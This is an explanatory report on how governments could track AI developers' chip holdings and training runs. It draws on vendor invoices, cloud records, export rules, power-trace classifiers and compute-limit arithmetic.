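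Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with an interval from 4.25 to 5.85 million. Epoch AI assumes that 69 percent of these were already running, or 3.42 million. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to Google Cloud, though it is unclear whether she meant chips, power or money. The cloud half includes some of DeepMind's work, because businesses buy access to its Gemini models there. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

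DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

DeepMind's computing capacity = 3.42 million × 46% ≈ 1.58 million H100-equivalents

The 46 percent rests on indirect evidence and could plausibly be anything from 32 to 67 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category that is mostly shared AI research, and Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around a million H100-equivalents for research alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at about 40 percent of all Google's computing. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with Google's own statement, because adding the chips that run Gemini for consumers could leave almost nothing for Google's other AI work outside the cloud business.

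Meta's AI laboratory competes for chips with the company's recommendation systems, which are large AI models that choose the posts and advertisements people see and earn money directly. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, but it then hired heavily for the laboratory and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory uses 52 percent of Meta's running chips, with a range from 33 to 81 percent, and calls the estimate "pretty rough".

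### What a government's copies would add

Nvidia's order book lists the chips, so an official who had it would not need to guess prices or product mixes. The server makers' invoices would show who bought them, replacing the analysts' estimates. Nvidia's own files may already contain some of that information. The company estimates its sales to indirect customers from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and it has attributed 76 percent of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers to end users in the United States and Europe.

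Delivery addresses would probably be the most valuable addition. An official could compare the chips shipped to an address with the site's electricity supply and permits, and look closely at any address that received thousands of chips but has no known data center. This could reveal sites under 10 MW, which are hard to find from the air. It could also link a company to a building whose permit lists only a shell company, unless the buyer used the same shell company for the chips.

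The invoices would help much less with Google and Meta. Even if an official knew for certain that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, DeepMind's share could still be anywhere from 32 to 67 percent, which puts its capacity between 1.1 and 2.3 million. That range is only slightly narrower than the one in the table. To narrow it further, the official would need Google's internal accounts of which teams used the chips. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the official would need their rental contracts.

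### Chips that companies design for themselves

Nvidia's sales records alone would badly understate Google's computing capacity. Of Google's 4.98 million H100-equivalents, only about 1.23 million come from Nvidia chips, and nearly all the rest come from TPUs, which Broadcom's invoices would cover. A government would need another set of records for Amazon's chips, which are too numerous to leave out. Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, or about 920,000 H100-equivalents.

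Meta and Microsoft also design chips. Epoch AI leaves these out of its totals because there are far fewer of them than of Google's or Amazon's, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands. A company that designs its own chips still has to pay a factory to make them, so a record exists even when no finished chip is sold, but an official has to know which supplier to ask for it.

In-house chips may soon become easier to track because Google is no longer the only buyer of its TPUs. Broadcom said in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of them, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke in March 2026 of one gigawatt for Anthropic that year. Epoch AI converts this into roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If Broadcom delivers them all, the invoices will list Anthropic as the buyer, and it will own more computing power than it was using in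 total at the end of 2025.

### Resale and diversion

An invoice records who bought a chip, but the buyer may send it somewhere else. The best-known recent allegations concern Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Its data centers allegedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered from Nvidia, and the missing ones may have gone to China in breach of American export controls.

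Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed on suspicion of smuggling, and the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, according to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. The listing is an administrative measure, not a court verdict, and the smuggling remains an allegation. If it is true, an official relying on Nvidia's invoices to Megaspeed could have placed the chips in the wrong country even if the invoices were accurate.

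A 2026 indictment accuses several Supermicro employees of sending at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, or about 1.5 to 8 percent of the world's stock. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI assumes that none came from the largest buyers.

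This has a limited effect on a count of American developers' chips, because these companies want to keep as many as they can get. Resale inside the United States is the bigger problem for an official looking for an undeclared cluster. A company that sells its chips to another American company normally breaks no export rule and need not tell Nvidia. The resale has its own invoice, but the official may never have heard of the seller who holds it. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that some cloud companies would have to verify where their chips are, but the requirement applies only overseas.

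### Chips in storage and chips in retirement

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a server maker. The chips may then spend months in assembly, transit or storage, or wait for a data center to get power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. An official who treated sales as running capacity would have overestimated it by a quarter to two-thirds.

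The delay also varies. CoreWeave said in early 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it was putting chips into service within weeks of getting access to a finished building. Many buyers of Blackwell racks waited months in early 2025 because the racks overheated. Chip sales are growing so fast that a small change in the delay greatly changes the estimate of running chips, and invoices do not record when a chip starts work. Vendors' sales figures also leave out chips they have made but not sold. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025.

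Old chips introduce an error in the other direction, because owners do not report when they switch a chip off. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years and starts its count in 2022, so some of the chips in its total have probably stopped working. The effect is small. Nvidia's computing revenue in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, about 4 percent of its computing revenue from the start of that year to October 2025. Even if owners had scrapped every chip from that first year, the count would fall by at most 4 percent, and probably less, because older chips do less computing per dollar.

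Old chips matter more when the official is looking for a small cluster. CoreWeave had 17,000 chips at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI thinks it has probably retired many of them. Someone who bought a few thousand used chips from several such owners would not appear in any chip maker's sales records.

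## Using cloud records and power traces to see who ran what

A vendor's invoice shows who bought a chip, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, so an official has to check the cloud company's accounts to see who used them.

### What a cloud company knows about a customer

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) study how a regulator could add up one developer's use of several cloud accounts, starting from what providers already record. A provider has the customer's name, billing address and payment details, and the times and network addresses of the customer's logins. Because it allocates the machines, it knows how many servers the customer reserved, for how long, and which chips they contain. It also monitors the traffic between the servers, the data entering and leaving the cluster, and the energy the servers use. Some providers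 measure how busy each chip is.

Providers don't normally collect the customer's code, training data or settings, because that would breach the customer's privacy. A provider may therefore know that a customer kept 20,000 chips busy for 90 days but not what the customer used them for. The customer could have trained one large model, run hundreds of small experiments, generated synthetic training data or answered questions from the public.

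The layout of a cluster and its traffic help show whether a customer is using it for training or inference. A large pre-training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast links, while inference can run on separate groups of servers. A customer that pays for 20,000 chips on one fast network probably intends to train on them at least some of the time. A training cluster also has much less traffic with the outside world than a public service, which exchanges data with its users all day. But traffic is a poor guide to a model that a developer uses only internally, because the questions and answers may never leave the cluster.

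Account records may be least informative for the largest customers. Anthropic's contract for all of Colossus 1 identifies the user and the size of the cluster, but doesn't distinguish between the training runs, experiments and services on it. If a customer rents bare machines and installs its own software, the provider may also be unable to measure how busy the chips are. Cloud companies also rent capacity from each other and resell it, so the account holder is sometimes another cloud company.

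The Stored Communications Act, which probably covers companies that rent computing power to the public, limits which customer records American officials can get from them. With a subpoena, they can get a customer's name, address, means of payment, and the length and type of service. They need a warrant or a court order for most other account records, probably including chip activity and network traffic. A court grants the order only if the records are relevant to a criminal investigation, and training a large model is not a crime. The act restricts only what providers may hand over, so an agency with authority over the developer could still demand the developer's own copies of its cloud bills.

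### Proposals to make cloud companies report

Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed a similar role for cloud companies, which would keep records on large AI customers, check whether they follow the rules and in some cases enforce them.

Seferis and Fist build on that proposal. In their version, providers would report every sufficiently large job and its owner to each other or to a central regulator, perhaps with a customer number in place of the legal name. The regulator could then add up one developer's jobs across several providers. No single provider can do this for a customer like OpenAI, which rents from several. Heim and colleagues also suggested that chips could one day certify facts about a job without exposing the code or data. They estimated that building this into chips and servers would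 take two to four years.

The scheme assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run. That is plausible for the United States, where a few companies own most of the chips. But the largest providers are not neutral. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three develop their own models. A provider that has invested in its customer has a reason to interpret an ambiguous job in the customer's favor. A regulator would do better to demand fixed figures, such as chips, hours and traffic, than to ask the provider what it thinks the customer was doing.

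In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department when they knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The department left the technical definition of such a model for later.

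Providers would have had to ask every customer enough to identify the foreign ones, so the rule would also have improved their records on Americans. They would not have had to report an American developer's training run, though. The proposal was not final when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on training runs. The department could still adopt the customer identification requirement, because it rests on a separate order he signed in January 2021.

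### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim final rule on November 16, 2026. The rule took effect three days later, although the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license to ship advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will supply a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data center that starts serving such a customer after the chips arrive also needs a license. Data centers that were already doing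 so have 90 days from the effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to get one.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores 15,832 based on its speed on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives a similar figure of 750. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), capacity at several sites counts together if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning that they share work over a network.

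This threshold is very low by the standards of frontier AI. At 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would perform between 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than half the amount that brings a model under the European Union's rules on systemic risk. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers that Epoch AI tracks, uses about 800 times as many chips.

The rule should improve customer records abroad. It requires exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data center's checks on its customers, including their direct and indirect owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center cannot or will not supply the information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping the chips.

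These records will contain little about American developers, because the rule doesn't cover an American company that rents chips from an American provider in Virginia. The most useful part for tracking them covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which now generally require a license. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipment, so BIS should learn how many chips American companies receive in those five countries.

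The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company challenging the rule could use both facts in court.

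One exemption lets a data center serve a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses products for online shoppers, without a license. But a cloud company normally can't see its customer's model, so it would have to take the customer's word or find another way to tell what the chips are computing.

### Developers that run their own data centers

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own most of the chips their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI estimates that these laboratories together had about half the computing power of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. No outside cloud company has customer records for that computing power that an official could request.

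For a company running its own chips, the equivalent of cloud account records is the log of its scheduling software, which assigns chips to jobs. The log typically shows who submitted a job, how many chips it used, and when it started and finished. It can show who ran what better than a cloud account can, because it separates one job from another. However, the company under examination writes the log, and only that company can hand it over.

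An official who obtains the scheduler's log can check it against electricity records. Suppose the log at the invented 140-megawatt site shows half the chips idle for a month, while the utility's meter stays close to 140 megawatts. A busy chip draws far more power than an idle one, so some jobs must be missing from the log. The check would not show what kind of work those jobs were.

### Telling training from inference

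Several research groups published experiments in 2026 on whether outsiders can tell what a chip is doing from physical measurements such as its power use. Their methods depend on a difference between training and inference. In each training step, the model processes some data (the forward pass), then the chips calculate how to adjust each of the model's weights (the backward pass) and change the weights (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

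Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings per second. They made 930 recordings of five seconds each. Of these, 680 came from 17 publicly available models, each recorded during inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. They used the recordings to build a classifier that separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models whose recordings were not used to build it.

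Training made up 510 of the 930 recordings, so a program that always guessed "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The optimizer update helped most in identifying training, because during it the chip mostly waits for memory and its power drops briefly. Accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so the method doesn't depend on such frequent readings. But they chose settings that ensured every training recording contained at least one complete update. If a large run took longer than five seconds per step, some recordings would miss the update.

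The probe's main advantage is that the operator can't change its readings through software. Its main drawback is that somebody has to attach it, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably staff on site at all times. All the chips in a synchronised training run do similar work, so probes on a small random sample might be enough, but the experiment involved only one chip.

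Data centers can also collect figures such as power, temperature and memory use from Nvidia's management software without slowing the chips down. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that used nine of these figures, read once a second, from 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, but when the researchers disguised training in ways it had not encountered, it caught only 43 to 87 percent of the hardest cases.

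Even at 98.2 percent, the classifier would raise many false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the 30-second periods without training. If those errors were spread evenly, an honest operator would trigger three or four false alarms per chip every hour. If 10 percent of the periods an official checks contained training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 of every 1,000 periods and wrongly flag about 28, so more than a fifth of its alarms would be false. An official would have to combine many readings before acting.

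The method suits cloud companies best. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a cloud customer controls only its own software, while the provider controls the machine and can read the chip's figures directly. Someone who runs their own data center controls both and could report false figures, so the method would need tamper-resistant chips and a secure way to send the readings. For Google or Meta, the 98.2 percent figure applies only if the company reports honestly or its chips have protections they don't yet have.

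### A meter on the whole building

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter on a data center's power supply could detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results together. Their power use, and with it the whole building's, rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times.

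The rhythm of a training run drifts because each step waits for the slowest chip, and chips may overheat or network links become congested. The researchers therefore adapted a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches to track drifting signals. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent when the building's main workload was inference.

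All the recordings were simulated. The model of training came from published research on how data centers affect the grid. The researchers designed the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with measurements from real servers, but they plan a test on real equipment. The simulated building was also an easy case in one respect, because the main training run accounted for 90 percent of the AI computers' peak power. Many real sites divide their chips among several large jobs.

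### Ordinary meters are too slow

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the researchers reduced the rate to one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, and at one every two seconds it was no better than chance. Utilities commonly record a large customer's consumption in 15-minute intervals. Each interval contains about 900 cycles of a one-second rhythm, so the highs and lows cancel out in the average.

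An official could still learn a little from 15-minute data. Public demand for an AI service varies with the time of day, while a training run draws about the same power day and night, so a flat power curve is weak evidence of training. It is weak because a developer can fill the quiet hours with experiments or non-urgent inference, which flattens the curve whatever the main job is.

To use the rhythm, a government would have to install a faster meter or find one already in place. Some substations have phasor measurement units, which typically report the state of the grid 30 or more times a second. If one of these measures the current to a single large data center, the utility may already have fast enough readings. Grid operators also want these readings because the power swings from large training runs can be big enough to cause engineering problems.

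### Work that looks like training

An alarm from the building's meter shows only that the load has a steady rhythm. According to Kimpson and colleagues, several things besides training can cause one. Ordinary scientific software or a faulty control system may repeat a similar cycle. Some inference is also regular, for example when a developer runs a finished model through thousands of test questions in large batches. A chip's own power management can produce a rhythm too. On a single Nvidia A100, the researchers found one at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied.

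Measurements at the chip can also confuse training with inference. During inference, reading the prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units very busy, much as training does, while writing the answer mostly involves waiting for memory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) repeated the probe experiment with 300 new recordings and a slower instrument. The new classifier scored 0.933, close to Gargiulo and Kulp's 0.955, on a measure that gives equal weight to training, inference and other work. But when Kimpson tried it on a different model, it labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. Of the two classifiers Gargiulo and Kulp had published, one made the same mistake on every recording of prompt reading and the other on only 2.4 percent.

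Kimpson therefore suggests recording the work that an operator has declared and flagging anything that looks different. In a test, this flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The result also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson took them from about four minutes of a single day, the check wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

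This alarm means the work was not on the list, and harmless non-AI work set it off 99.8 percent of the time. Such an alarm may suit an inspector who enforces an agreement that requires an operator to declare every workload. No American law requires a developer to do that, and a research cluster runs so many new experiments that its list would soon be out of date.

### Reinforcement learning and the limits of detection

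A more basic difficulty is that some training is mostly inference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is ordinary inference, and it usually takes more computing than adjusting the weights. A detector that correctly labels the chips doing this work as running inference would miss most of the training run.

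Suppose a developer uses 12,000 chips for reinforcement learning, 10,000 to write attempts and 2,000 to adjust the model. A perfect detector on every chip would count only one-sixth of them as training, although all 12,000 are improving the same model and California's law counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold. A power meter on the building would do no better, because the chips adjusting the model would use about 17 percent of the power. That is far below the 90 percent in the simulation, so the 96 percent detection rate does not apply. Generating synthetic data for a later training run causes the same problem, because it is entirely inference.

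Even a perfect detector of training runs would answer only a small part of the question for an official who studies domestic developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google openly train models all the time, so detecting a run at one of their sites would reveal nothing new. Detection would be more useful at a site that a company says only serves customers, or at one that no known developer claims to use. Even there, the official would need to know how large the run was.

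Power readings put only a loose limit on how much computation was done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the energy a chip uses per operation varies with its voltage, the format of the numbers and where in memory they are stored. Very different amounts of computation can therefore produce the same power curve. The limit becomes much tighter if an inspector can rerun the declared work and measure the energy it uses, but that requires the operator's code and data as well as its electricity records.

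## Estimating the largest training run the records allow

An official who knows how many chips a company has can calculate the largest training run they could perform, without measuring anything inside the data center. The formula has four terms:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × fraction of peak speed achieved

Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses this formula for models whose developers do not publish a total. For example, OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumes that the run reached 30 percent of it. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

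Frontier developers rarely publish chip-days, so the official would start from the number of chips. Suppose the records show a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100's 8-bit peak is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so the cluster could perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at peak speed. At 40 percent of peak, it would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and six times the threshold in California and New York.

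### Peak speed and the 40 percent

Forty percent is the middle of the 30 to 50 percent range that Epoch AI considers typical for large training runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who give the same formula, recommend 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other models, but say they are uncertain which figure is best. In the example, using 30 percent gives 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and using 50 percent gives 7.7 × 10^26.

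The number format matters more, because at the H100's slower 16-bit speed the same cluster would perform half as much, about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders often don't know which format a developer used. Denain and Wu assume 16-bit unless the developer says otherwise, and only one of the models they studied, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit. Their range of 15 to 35 percent is a share of the 16-bit speed. The invented 140 MW site would perform 2.6 × 10^26 to 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at those shares of the 8-bit speed, but half as much in 16-bit.

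Grok 4 is a rough test of the 40 percent figure. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for 102 days. At 40 percent of their 8-bit peak, the chips would have performed 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 5 × 10^26, which implies 29 percent of the 8-bit peak, or 57 percent of the 16-bit peak. The test is weak because the estimates of both hours and FLOP rely largely on vague public statements by xAI.

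Reinforcement learning achieves a much lower fraction of peak speed, because most of the work is inference. Denain and Wu give 5 to 20 percent in the body of their article and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about this figure. At 5 to 20 percent of the 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform between 4 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An official who assumed 40 percent of the 8-bit speed would overestimate such a run by a factor of 4 to 16, and might wrongly conclude that it had crossed California's threshold.

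The running time is also a guess unless a meter or a cloud account shows when the work started and stopped. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days to train, and using 165 days instead of 90 in the example would raise the total by 83 percent. Epoch AI also finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so 90 days may not stay typical.

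A government that can question the developer has a better method, which needs no assumption about speed. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Running a language model on one token takes about two FLOP for each weight in use, and the backward pass takes twice as much again:

training FLOP = 6 × weights in use × tokens processed

A model that uses a trillion weights and trains on 100 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as in the example. Epoch AI prefers this method whenever it has the figures, but a company can easily keep both the weight count and the token count secret.

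### The limit for a whole company

Under the same assumptions, the chip formula gives about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days for all of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly twenty times the Grok 4 estimate.

To use all its computing for one training run, OpenAI would have to cut off every customer and stop all other research. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. If the half used for inference keeps serving customers, the limit falls to 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

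Most of the research half goes to experiments. Final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research spending on computing in 2024. The same share of 870,000 H100-equivalents is about 84,000, which would perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. This matches the Grok 4 estimate almost exactly, but the match is partly luck. The 9.6 percent is also an average for the year, and a company can do few or no final training runs for months and then put a large part of its chips into one. If OpenAI put a whole year's computing for final runs into a single 90-day run, it would occupy about 340,000 H100-equivalents.

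| Chips assigned to one run | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's chips | 1,740,000 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| All chips for research and development | 870,000 | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| A year's share for final runs, used in 90 days | 340,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Average share for final runs | 84,000 | 5 × 10^26 |

Judging by GPT-4.5, the two middle rows are the most realistic limits. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s from about May to September 2024. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents during 2024, so it probably had around 200,000 in the middle of the run. GPT-4.5 would then have used 20 to 50 percent of OpenAI's capacity. The same share of the capacity at the end of 2025 is 350,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

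Published estimates of real runs are much lower. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though developers have released newer models without disclosing their size. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about an eighth of what the estimated 209,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2024 could have performed in 90 days. Epoch AI based the Opus 4 figure mainly on comparisons with other models and labels it "Speculative", its lowest confidence grade, which can mean the figure is up to 31 times too high or too low.

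A bigger research budget doesn't necessarily mean a bigger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, using a smaller model. An official who scaled up the GPT-4.5 run in line with spending would have expected GPT-5's run to be 1.8 times as large.

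The limit also rises quickly. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing capacity to grow about fourfold again during the year, which would put the company-wide limit near 4 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of December. An official who wants to know about a particular run has to find out what the company is doing with the rest of its chips.

### The unexplained remainder

An official can try to do this by subtraction:

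unexplained remainder = chips running − chips serving customers − chips doing declared research

Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents running. Its sales and customer traffic account for 500,000, and it tells the government that experiments and announced training runs use another 400,000. That leaves 100,000, enough for the 6 × 10^26 FLOP run in the first example.

The error in each term can be larger than this remainder. The number of chips OpenAI is running is uncertain by about a quarter, even though OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity. The same uncertainty for the invented developer is 250,000 H100-equivalents.

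The customers' share is harder to estimate. Suppose customers paid the developer $17.5 billion in a year and half of that covered the computing that served them, a share that Epoch AI considered plausible for OpenAI in 2024. At $2 per H100-hour, $8.75 billion pays for 500,000 H100-equivalents running all year. If serving customers took 40 or 60 percent of revenue instead, the number would be 400,000 or 600,000, a change as large as the whole remainder. The hourly price matters even more, since Epoch AI's range of $1.50 to $3 gives 330,000 to 670,000. Sales figures also exclude free users.

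Customer traffic covers the free users, but converting it to a number of chips introduces other errors. Epoch AI has built an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs a model on long tasks. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved about half the predicted throughput in a test with the model Kimi K3. If the official's prediction were too high by the same factor, the developer would need a million chips to serve its customers, not 500,000, and the remainder of 100,000 chips that the official calculated would not exist.

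The type of chip can push the estimate the other way. On the same index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, although a chip of its generation counts as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Traffic that would occupy 500,000 H200s would therefore occupy only 62,500 GB300s, or about 156,000 H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, while this kind of inference also depends heavily on memory and the links between chips.

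The sales, the traffic and the chips must also cover the same customers. If an official counted the traffic from OpenAI models that Microsoft sells to its own customers, but not the Microsoft chips that run them, the remainder would be too small. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the computing in such arrangements and records all the revenue as its own, so the same subtraction would not give comparable results for the two companies.

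The figure for research computing comes from the developer, whose categories may not suit the official's purpose. Reports on OpenAI's 2024 finances listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for that year's share of research computing, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Over four years, the total would be $7 billion. No outsider knows how OpenAI distinguished training from research.

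If the errors are independent, the official can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With errors of 250,000 for the chips running, 100,000 for customers and 80,000 for research, the combined error is about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The estimated remainder of 100,000 is smaller than this error, so the true remainder could easily be zero. An undeclared run of 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times the estimate for Grok 4, could also go unnoticed within the error.

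A government with vendor invoices, leases and the developer's own accounts could reduce these errors. If they fell to 50,000, 50,000 and 40,000 chips, the combined error would be about 81,000, still enough to hide a run the size of Grok 4. For a remainder of 100,000 to be twice the error, the official would have to know every term well enough to keep the combined error within 50,000 chips, or 5 percent of the company's total.

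Stock exchange filings, which Denain and Wu call their best source so far, may help with the spending figures. According to thezvi's *AI #192*, Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026 but still had to fill in many of the numbers. Such a filing can replace press reports of what a company spent on computing, but it may not separate spending on a final training run from spending on experiments.

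The subtraction is more useful when an official repeats it every quarter. If the official's assumption about how much computing it takes to serve customers is wrong, it is wrong in much the same way each time, so most of the error disappears from the change between quarters. A remainder that jumped from 100,000 to 300,000 while the company's chips and traffic barely changed would deserve an explanation. Frontier developers' chips and traffic have seldom been stable enough to make this comparison easy.

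A large remainder may have an innocent explanation, such as chips that are idle, generating synthetic data or running models for the developer's own staff. A small remainder doesn't rule out a secret training run either, because a developer that reports the run as "experiments" leaves no remainder, however good the other records are. To catch that, the official would need the developer's scheduling log, which would distinguish a single job that held 100,000 chips for three months from thousands of short experiments.

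### Runs across several sites

A single building can be a poor basis for estimating the largest run. Each building at OpenAI's Abilene campus has 103 MW of IT power. If it is filled with Nvidia GB200 chips, at 2,090 watts and 2.53 H100-equivalents each, it has about 125,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent of the 8-bit peak. The six buildings that Oracle had delivered by September 2026 could together perform 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the limit an official would estimate for the campus from records for only one building.

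The same problem arises when the buildings are in different states. Chips in a pre-training run have to combine their results several times a second. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that every extra connection adds a delay, and that light travels through fibre at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A signal therefore takes about five milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres, and the chips also have to wait for an enormous amount of data to pass through cables of limited capacity. With DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites merge their results, so they communicate less often. Researchers have used it to train a model with 10 billion weights, which is small compared with frontier models.

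Large companies appear to be splitting some runs already. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, though it is not clear how many or how far apart. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, has said that Microsoft signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centers, according to Transformer. Power shortages give companies another reason to split runs. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW by 2030 if past trends continue, and they expect companies to respond by spreading runs over several locations. They count each campus as a separate system, so the sites of a split run would appear in their data as unrelated supercomputers.

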